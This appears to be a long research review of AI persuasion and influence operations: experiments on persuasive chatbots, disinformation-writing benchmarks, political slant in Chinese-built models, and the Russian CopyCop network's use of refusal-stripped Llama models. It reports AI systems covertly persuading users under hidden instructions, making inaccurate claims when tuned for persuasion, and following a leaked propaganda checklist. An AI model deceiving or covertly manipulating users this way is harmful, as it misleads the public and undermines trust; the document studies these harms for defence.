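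Velez and colleagues used an open reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but it predicted which replies users would like rather than which would persuade them. Neither their experiment nor Hackenburg and colleagues' tested whether an open reward model could replace GPT-4o in predicting persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That seems right about computing power, but an operator without good data on what persuades people might not get the same results.

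### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but barely changed their persuasiveness.

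Larger models made more accurate claims when all the models had the same final training. The pattern was less predictable when developers had done that training themselves. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best techniques, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most promising mix of model, instruction, training and personalisation. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained about 22 claims each, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate (29.7% in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 preprint), compared with 16.0% in the average condition. The hosted models were generally the strongest, so these figures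 are not an estimate of what an open model could do.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the models' false claims were a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models were more persuasive. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion. A model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

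They also tested directly whether lying helps, by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary fact-based instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups received a similar mix of true and false claims. A model that fabricated most of its evidence might have been more or less persuasive.

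A campaign could therefore spread many false claims without asking the model for any. Responsible campaigners would have to check the model's output, which would add to their costs, but a propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy could skip that step.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Participants on Prolific are not a representative sample of the UK. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their main results to match the census by age, sex and education, and the findings hardly changed. They expect comparisons between techniques to carry over to other groups better than the absolute effect sizes will.

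A more serious limitation is that people may report a new opinion in a survey without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) that AI can influence political behaviour as well as attitudes. Votes are harder to study because the secret ballot prevents researchers from seeing how individuals voted.

Perhaps the biggest problem is that people may give political arguments less attention outside an experiment. All the participants were paid, and those in the treatment groups got a political argument whether they wanted one or not. AISI and Hackenburg and colleagues both doubt that many people would choose such long, fact-heavy conversations in everyday life.

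Velez and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income. It could do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when a related subject such as jobs or taxes came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. DeepSeek V3.2 was the default model, and only 28% of participants switched to the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, during the eight weeks. The results therefore apply mainly to an open-weight model, although the researchers ran it through Amazon's cloud service.

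The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also expressed these effects as vote shifts in a hypothetical referendum, counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote. The hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

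One reason for the weak effect was that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform halfway through to create more openings. But they estimated that even people who received a persuasive message moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is a weak form of persuasion, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

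Participants in the hidden-campaign group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A more aggressive campaign might persuade more people, but it would be easier to notice.

Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they deliberately kept their instructions restrained and did not train the models for persuasion, which should have made it harder. They also point out that even a very small effect could matter in a close election.

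An operator who self-hosted a similar chatbot would still have to find users. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, offering to pay them to use a chatbot, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

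## Laboratory tests of disinformation writing and built-in slant

Researchers can't ethically run a disinformation campaign on the public, so they often test models without a real audience. In most of these tests, they tell a model to deceive, then check whether it complies and how good the result is. But a model can also mislead without being told to, by giving a slanted answer to an honest question. Refusal training does little to prevent this because the request is innocent, and there is no operator to catch.

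### Obedience and refusals

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with DisElect, a set of 2,200 prompts about British politics. Nine of the models were open-weight, and the newest was Meta's Llama 3 from April 2024. Half of the prompts involved false voting information, such as a new polling date in a particular town. The other half named members of Parliament, often with an invented scandal such as the misuse of campaign funds. The prompts covered four stages of an operation: a news article, a profile for a fake account, a post reacting to the news, and a reply agreeing with the post.

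Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for prompts about politicians and 6.8% for those about voting. The three models that refused most were much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They refused prompts about female Labour politicians most often and those about male Conservatives least often. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the 50 ordinary election questions included for comparison.

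These low refusal rates are less alarming than they may seem, because many of the prompts looked like ordinary writing requests, such as one for the Twitter biography of a left-wing resident of a British town. Williams and colleagues don't claim that models should refuse such requests, and they doubt that safeguards in the model can ever stop this kind of misuse. They also didn't try to get around refusals, which a determined operator would do.

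A model may refuse a request for reasons unrelated to safety. *InfoOps Bench*, the 2026 test of content for influence operations, compared how often models wrote harmless political content with how often they wrote criticism of China of the kind that appears in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the China-critical ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). A safety test that only counts refusals could therefore make DeepSeek's models look more careful than they are. These refusals protect only China, and an operator who wants to attack China can download a different model.

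### Passing as human

Williams and colleagues also asked 2,340 people in the UK to label short texts as human-written or machine-written. Each participant saw a mix of texts, half from one model and half written by other researchers for the same prompts. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the model's texts as human. Llama 3 had the highest share, at 62%, followed by the hosted Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. Phi-2, an open model with only about two billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4.

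A score above 50% doesn't prove that readers couldn't tell the difference, since someone who labelled every text as human would give every model 100%. The comparison with the human texts is more informative, and on average the texts by Llama 3 and Gemini passed as human more often than the human ones did. But the two scores are linked. Participants probably expected about half the texts to be machine-written, so whenever they mistook a machine's text for a person's, they became more likely to suspect a text that a person had written.

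The models did worse with local detail. In one of the three experiments, Londoners read posts falsely claiming that the date of local elections had changed, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini outscored the human writers. All models averaged 44% on these posts, compared with 53% on left-wing posts about a politician and 48% on right-wing ones. Some of this gap may come from refusals, which are easy to recognise as machine-written.

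The models might do better or worse on a real platform. People scrolling through a feed aren't looking for machine text, and they rarely see 15 versions of a post by the same model, so machine-written posts might pass as human more easily there. But the human texts in the study came from researchers imitating propaganda, and genuine posts might have been harder to match. The models are more than two years old, and newer models in this study generally passed more often.

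### Keeping up a persona

A fake account has to stay in character from one post to the next. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London tested whether four small models running on consumer hardware could do this. Three were open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome. Olejnik gave them eight political personas, from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The models answered the original post in half of the tests and the comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other half.

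Another copy of Alibaba's model, Qwen3 30B, acted as the judge and found no refusals among the 11,520 replies. It also rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well the style, tone and political stance matched the persona. Every model averaged above 4 when the judge saw only the persona and the reply. The design of the persona affected the results more than the choice of model. When the far-left and far-right personas answered an original post, 42% to 64% of their replies were extreme by the judge's scores, depending on the model. When they answered a counterargument, the range was 69% to 85%.

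No human checked these ratings. Olejnik repeated the scoring with the judge's randomness turned off, and the average scores changed by at most 0.06 points. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could have been making the same mistakes every time. Williams and colleagues also used a model to sort replies into refusals and other categories, but they checked it against 100 replies they had labelled by hand. It was 96% accurate for refusals and 86% accurate for the other categories.

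Using Qwen3 to judge its own replies might have inflated its scores, but it gave them the lowest average persona rating of the four models. The ideology score is a more serious concern because it included a bonus for typical cues, such as nationalist themes in a far-right reply. A caricature might therefore score higher than a reply that sounds like a real person, even though a covert account needs to sound real.

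Olejnik asked for replies of about 300 characters, which a computer could check without a judge. Depending on the model, only 3% to 25% of replies to original posts came within 20% of that length. For replies to counterarguments, the range was 20% to 59%. Length matters little to a propagandist, but models that miss a simple target this often may not follow the rest of the persona as closely as the ratings suggest.

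The test also covered consistency across subjects but not over time. Each reply was a separate task of a few sentences in English, so the models never had to match what a persona had claimed about its job or family a month earlier.

### Simulated campaigns

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates entire campaigns on an artificial social network. A language model controls all the users. Most are "civilians", who read, post and follow each other, while a smaller group of operators promotes a message, guided by a hidden manager. Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian sees a post, a model judges whether it is relevant and how persuasive it is, and a fixed formula sets how far the civilian's score moves.

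The main measure is directional lift, the extra movement toward the campaign's goal when the operators are present. The researchers simulate the same population with and without operators, then calculate:

directional lift = q × (change in average score with operators − change without them)

Here q is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the score and −1 if it aims to lower it. Suppose average trust in institutions falls from 6.0 to 5.5 with operators and from 6.0 to 5.8 without them. If the campaign aims to lower trust, the lift is −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2), or 0.3 points on the ten-point scale.

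The researchers simulated each campaign 13 times, with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. The lift was 0.130 for increasing trust in Russia, 0.132 for increasing support for eating insects, and 0.336 for reducing trust in public institutions. They ran a larger simulation, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, only to show that the system could work at that size.

The researchers decided in advance how the simulated civilians would respond, so these figures don't estimate real persuasion. The formula multiplies the judge's persuasiveness rating by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and an update rate that the researchers set for each attitude. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the lift, even if the operators wrote the same posts. All three results are statistically significant, but this only means that the simulation produces the difference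 reliably, and more runs would provide no further evidence about real people.

Another weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the posts, chose the civilians' actions and rated how persuasive the posts were in the reported runs. If it overrates its own style of argument, the measured lift will be too high. The simulated operators also had unusually good access to their audience. There was one operator for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator's account or posts.

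Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't measure real-world persuasion or effectiveness. They intend the simulator for research and defensive exercises, where it could show what traces a coordinated campaign leaves when each post looks ordinary. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which Olejnik co-wrote with Schroeder, Lutscher and others, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine human staff and AI to come first.

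### Answers that change with the language

In the tests so far, models wrote propaganda on request. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) instead asked models to assess ten Russian narratives about Ukraine, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Each model had to divide 100% between the Russian narrative and the factual position. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three versions fine-tuned by other developers. They asked every question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, both as a detailed analytical task and in a more casual form.

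The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the factual position in the analytical task in Russian.

| Model | Intended users | Factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | General | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa, a model for Ukrainian users, was the least resistant to the Russian narratives, while Saiga, a model for Russian users, was the most resistant. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. In the analytical task, Lapa scored 9.5 points below the average of the four models in English, 12 points below in Ukrainian and 18.5 points below in Russian.

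Kamińska and Klynina call this a paradox. They speculate that Lapa's fine-tuning may have included little political argument in Russian, whereas Saiga's may have included material that rebuts these narratives. Lapa is the only evidence for the paradox, because MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukraine, did almost as well as Saiga. The results support a more modest conclusion, that a model's answers can't be reliably predicted from who it was built for and that developers should test it in every language its intended users speak.

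The percentages aren't always a reliable guide to what a model wrote. Gemma concluded in Russian that the evidence favored the factual position on whether Ukrainians are a distinct people, but gave that position only 35%. When the researchers asked more casually, it gave 75%. The models were steadier on heavily documented events. All four gave the factual position on Crimea's annexation 75% in the analytical task in Russian, and Lapa never went below 60% on the atrocities in Bucha.

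Chinese models can also answer the same question differently depending on the language. Colville, Yang and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3 about human rights in Xinjiang for *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the research group China Media Project. In English the model aggressively defended the Chinese government, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

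### Political slant that survives retraining

Chinese law requires AI developers to restrict political content, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this through training and through filters on their services. A downloaded model keeps the effects of the training but does not include the filters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

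The downloadable version of a model can be more slanted than the hosted one. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable Kimi K2 Thinking followed official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, although the service cut off other answers partway through. Results can also differ between hosting companies. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but a copy hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. Colville and colleagues warn that hosting companies sometimes run different versions of a model, so tests of one copy may not apply to another.

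Other developers have had trouble removing the slant. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on material covering 300 censored topics and called the result R1-1776. The China Media Project (2025) tested it and found that most of the model's English answers had become more nuanced, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed and still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China "since ancient times".

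Slant in Chinese models can also pass into products that companies in other countries build on them. Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built a model for Japanese users on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked it about Xinjiang, it replied in one test, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users that runs on DeepSeek's V3, gave balanced information about Taiwan's history in English. When the researchers added a stray apostrophe to the question, it switched to the official Chinese position.

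Developers and governments can add their own slant. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. When they asked about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, the English answer gave the facts, but the Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a Ugandan chatbot based on Qwen3 that repeats Beijing's preferred narratives and softens criticism of Uganda's government.

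Colville and colleagues examined models from ten companies, including Chinese models and others built on them, and found none completely free of Chinese political guidance. Complete freedom from guidance is a demanding standard, and the finding doesn't show how often a typical user would get a slanted answer. The study was qualitative, and the researchers usually repeated a question only if they doubted the first response. Some of their evidence about the models' hidden reasoning is also weak. They started Qwen3's reasoning with a sentence about remembering its training on what to say about China, then treated the list of rules that followed as instructions from that training. A model might produce such a list just by continuing the text, whether or not the rules existed.

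Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a contrasting result from the AI company CTGT. The company trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation, and found that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. For example, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one acknowledged them.

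This is consistent with the findings on R1-1776, because fine-tuning starts with the slanted weights, while distillation passes on only what appears in the outputs. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so the training material may have contained little Chinese politics. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

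Political slant can also arise without deliberate controls. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that identified more than three million Chinese-language documents from Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of text for training language models. Several American models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, could reproduce distinctive phrases from this kind of material 3% to nearly 10% of the time. Reproducing a phrase isn't the same as endorsing it, but developers who avoid Chinese models may still be training their own on Chinese propaganda.

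## Influence operations found to run open models

The best-documented influence operation to use an open-weight model is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites that tries to weaken support for Ukraine. Its operators started with hosted models. Investigators believe they later switched to running published variants of Meta's Llama 3, altered to remove most refusals, on their own servers. CopyCop is also known as Storm-1516, although some researchers use that name for the whole campaign and CopyCop only for its websites.

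### From hosted models to private servers

The American security company Recorded Future identified the CopyCop network in March 2024. Its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* describes how the operators used language models to copy, translate and slant stories from mainstream outlets, then published them on sites posing as American, British and French media. The network had strong ties to DCWeekly, the website of John Mark Dougan, a US citizen who fled to Russia in 2016.

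*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study in *PNAS Nexus*, compared DCWeekly's output before and after the site adopted an OpenAI model. The site published more articles afterwards, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study covered only one website, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the model from other changes, such as new funding or staff.

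At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and he called for models trained from a Russian perspective. He objected to the political slant of Western models, a motive that cost models do not include.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites that the CopyCop network set up between January and September 2025. This total combines 94 sites aimed at Germany's February election with at least 200 others, of which 141 posed as French outlets and 35 as American ones. "About 300" is safer, because the two minimum figures add up to 294 and the second appears to include nine versions of one fake fact-checking site. That site published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had never used before.

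The websites mostly publish large numbers of machine-rewritten news articles, which make them look like working newspapers. Occasionally the operators use one to launch a false story, often with a forged document or a video of a supposed whistleblower, and friendly influencers then spread it on social media. Recorded Future thinks Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, prepare these stories. In 2024 it described the targeted stories that were gaining attention as human-made, unlike the network's AI-generated content.

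### Evidence for a self-hosted Llama model

Recorded Future expresses different levels of confidence in different parts of its account.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operators use language models to rewrite real news | Almost certain | Messages from a model left in published articles |
| They run altered models themselves instead of using commercial services | Very likely | Dougan's statements, a login page and a script he showed on camera |
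| The models are altered versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | Likely | Dougan's mention of Llama and a date in one leftover message |
| Russian military intelligence, the GRU, pays for the servers | Attributed to others | The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury |

The leftover messages are strong evidence that a model wrote the articles. In February 2025, one of the American sites published an article that included model output stating that the model couldn't visit websites and that its knowledge ended in January 2023, apparently without anyone at the site reading the article first.

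The evidence for self-hosting comes mostly from Dougan. At the Moscow round table he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles for fine-tuning. In a June 2025 interview with French media he claimed to use his own models, and the footage shows a script that calls a program for running models locally. Three months earlier, a web address linked to his projects had displayed the login page of a chat interface commonly used with self-hosted models.

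Dougan's own claims are unreliable because he has an interest in seeming independent of Western technology, and the network often taunts its investigators. In March 2025 it registered a site called "News Guard Parody", named after an organisation that had called him its disinformer of the year. The login page and the script are stronger evidence than his claims. They show that he could run a model privately, but not that he used this model to write a particular article or that he had stopped using hosted services.

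The evidence for which exact models were used is much weaker. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model whose knowledge ended close to January 2023 and found one with a stated cutoff of March 2023. It allowed for a mismatch because models often get this date slightly wrong. It then picked the two most popular altered versions as the most likely candidates, but popularity is weak evidence of what one operator in Moscow downloaded. The report also calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. According to Meta, the smaller Llama 3 model has the March 2023 cutoff, while Llama 3.1's knowledge runs to December 2023, so the date suggests the base model was Llama 3.

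Recorded Future did not itself establish that the GRU funded the servers, but it judges that Dougan very likely operates the websites with support from the GRU and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. If the reports of GRU funding are right, cost had little to do with the choice of model, because a military intelligence service could easily afford the $600 that Musser estimated for setting up a fine-tuned open model.

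### Instructions left in the French articles

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined the French part of the network in much more detail. Starting from lists published by Recorded Future and by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, they collected 2,646 articles from 84 websites, covering the year to December 2025. Hosting companies were already taking sites down, so the collection contains only what was still reachable and isn't representative. They compared these articles with 2,385 on similar subjects from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

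The researchers used an open model from Alibaba to search the articles for traces of the writing process, and found some on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the text included the writing model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original story didn't mention President Macron. Another 81 included text in which the model took on a role, typically an expert with more than 30 years of experience, and most of these came from one website. A further 42 contained stray English. Each article received only one label, so the counts add up to 238 articles, or 9% of the collection.

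This percentage is approximate, because nobody checked the detector against articles labelled by people. Some of the English text may also not have come from a language model. One example, an invitation to subscribe and receive the latest posts by email, is standard text on WordPress sites, and the network used WordPress. Without the English category, the share falls to about 7%.

The most revealing trace was a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. The model had reported, point by point, how well it had followed ten instructions:

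1. Extract the article from the source.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Change the wording but keep the substance and the people.
4. Leave out any mention of other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn President Zelensky and Ukraine's leadership.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Concentrate on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Write about President Putin positively.
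10. Don't write about people who are not in the source.

Even a model that follows these instructions closely can produce poor propaganda, because the last instruction conflicts with several of the others whenever the source doesn't mention Macron, Zelensky or Putin. In this case the model resolved the conflict by adding political commentary, which made the article inconsistent. The article praises Putin's clear-sightedness in one paragraph, but elsewhere it rejects conspiracy theories and calls for balanced analysis based on evidence.

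The checklist is the model's account of its instructions, so the operators' exact wording may have differed. The checklist also comes from a single article. Icard and colleagues argue that the operators used the same instructions throughout, and they tested this by measuring features that the instructions should have produced.

| Measure | Newspaper articles | CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | 32% | 11% |
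| Objectivity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |

An analysis of tone found that the CopyCop articles were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. One article accused Macron's government of ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening an already critical economic situation.

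These differences fit the checklist, but they would probably appear in much human-written propaganda too. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in several ways, including who wrote the articles, for what purpose and for how many outlets. The 115 comments, especially those that refer to political figures missing from the source, are better evidence of a shared set of instructions.

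### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues also tried to use the text alone to check Recorded Future's identification of Llama 3. Their method, RAIDAR, relies on language models' tendency to change machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. A model asked to improve a passage will make fewer changes if the passage already resembles its own output.

The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections. Each model did so seven times, with instructions such as to polish the text or make it more concise. They scored how much of the original survived with this formula:

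similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If it takes 300 edits to turn a 1,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length, the similarity is 0.7. A model from the family that wrote the propaganda was expected to give the CopyCop articles a higher average score than the newspaper articles. Recorded Future suspected three of the seven models, and the other four served as a comparison.

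| Rewriting model | Suspected beforehand | Higher similarity for CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unaltered | Yes | Yes |
| Altered Llama 3 8B (two versions) | Yes | Yes, both |
| Mistral 7B | No | Yes, the largest difference |
| Zephyr 7B, based on Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No clear difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | No, the reverse |

All three suspected models passed the test, so the result is consistent with the use of Llama 3. If they had failed, that would have cast doubt on Recorded Future's account. But Mistral 7B, which nobody had suspected, fitted better than any of the three.

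Icard and colleagues raise one possible explanation, that the operators also used a Mistral model. Another is that the test can't distinguish the two model families. It measures whether a text resembles what a model would write, and models trained on similar material may write in similar ways. A model that tends to leave machine-written prose unchanged, whatever its source, could show a larger difference than the model that wrote the text. Icard and colleagues seem to favour this explanation when they describe a signal shared by Llama 3 and Mistral models.

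A test on articles of known origin would help to decide between these explanations. If Mistral 7B also left more of the text unchanged when Llama had written all the articles, its result here would be only weak evidence that it wrote these ones. Without such a test, the ranking of the five models that passed does not show which of them is more likely to have been used.

The test makes Gemma 2 and Qwen2 less likely and adds some independent support for Llama 3. It also can't show that the operators used an altered model, because the ordinary version of Llama passed too, and it can't rule out a hosted model, because all seven candidates were open-weight. The case that the operators ran the model themselves still rests on Recorded Future's evidence.

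### The drawbacks of altered models

Recorded Future believes altered local models probably make it harder for CopyCop to publish consistently without giving itself away. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, such as following instructions. The operators wanted each article in a fixed format that their software could process, and messages left on the sites suggest they struggled to get it. In June 2025, for example, a supposed exclusive on one American site ended with a note explaining that "this rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise.

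Alteration may not be the main cause of these mistakes. The suspected models have only 8 billion parameters, and in Olejnik's tests even unaltered models three to four times larger often missed a requested length. Operators using ChatGPT have made similar mistakes. To measure the effect of alteration, someone would have to give the original and altered versions of Llama the same rewriting task and compare their errors.

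The operators were also careless, since they could have caught many of the leaks before publication by searching for a few telltale phrases or having someone read the text. Better open models should make fewer such errors, and by 2025 the best were already well ahead of Llama 3. An operator might fix the problem just by switching to a newer model.

Investigators identified CopyCop's models largely because its operators were careless and talkative. A more disciplined group running the same models would leave far fewer clues, so the known users of open models are probably less careful than the unknown ones.

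### How far CopyCop's stories spread

When Recorded Future examined the 35 American sites, 29 had only republished rewritten news. The other six had carried the network's own false stories or appeared in social media posts. The network may have been holding the 29 in reserve, because it often leaves sites idle until it needs somewhere to launch a story.

Some CopyCop stories spread much further. Recorded Future rates them on the Breakout Scale, which was developed at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and sorts operations into six categories by how far their content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Category Three, where content reaches real audiences on several platforms, and Category Four, where it moves beyond social media into other media. It says they have also reached Category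 Five in the past, where celebrities or other prominent people amplify the content.

These ratings measure how far a story spread, not how many people believed it. Some of the spread came from the network's allies. Two other Russian influence networks picked up the June 2025 exclusive, which claimed that Russia was planning an enormous retaliatory strike on Ukraine. In another case, two influencers used identical wording to share links to a story about Moldova within 20 minutes of each other.

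The language model probably had little to do with the successes. Forged documents and staged interviews attracted attention, and influencers supplied the audience. The model filled the websites with ordinary news so that a false story would appear to come from a real newspaper.

An influence operation can fill its websites without a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website was full of real academic work. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Copying is free, but a language model can add a political slant and avoid the duplicate text that helps investigators connect sites. The open model therefore probably helped CopyCop more with concealment and reaching new languages than with the false stories that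 made it famous.

The articles may also have been meant to influence language models. Dougan has spoken openly about doing this by publishing large amounts of pro-Russian material that models would absorb in training or when they search the web. A site with no human readers could still serve this purpose. Recorded Future regards this as a serious risk, but its report doesn't measure whether CopyCop has changed any model's answers.

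### Operations that still use hosted models

Influence operators still use hosted models as well as open ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases in which they used Claude. The company stopped these between December 2025 and August 2026, and rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Use of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Four |
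| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Software for about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned accounts | Campaign plans, manuals, posts | Three |
| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | Batches of invented news | Three |
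| Network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonation, profiles, posts | Two |
| Kenyan operator | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, UN testimony, files on critics | Three |

The French agency's operation did nearly the same job as CopyCop, but with a hosted model. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and it rewrote real news with different slants for different audiences. It also required each article in a fixed format, which CopyCop's models seem to have had trouble producing. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement, so the stronger model didn't guarantee an audience, though the operation might have grown if Anthropic hadn't stopped it early.

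Claude's output reached the most people when the operator already had a broadcaster. The operation in the Central African Republic had a local radio station, and the Russian state media staff had television and news channels. Anthropic found most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no real engagement, which is consistent with the sceptics' argument that distribution matters more than writing.

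Anthropic's ratings are not fully comparable with those of other investigators. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, even though it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI placed the fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three because there were some signs of a real audience. Comparing average ratings for hosted and open models would therefore be misleading, even if there were enough cases.

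In October 2026, OpenAI reported its two highest-rated operations, a Russian campaign in Latin America (Category Five) and an Iranian one (Category Four), according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Most campaigns it tracks are rated One or Two. The Russian operators spread a fake recording in which a worker at Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government denied. The Iranian operators used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, but the articles often drew few comments.

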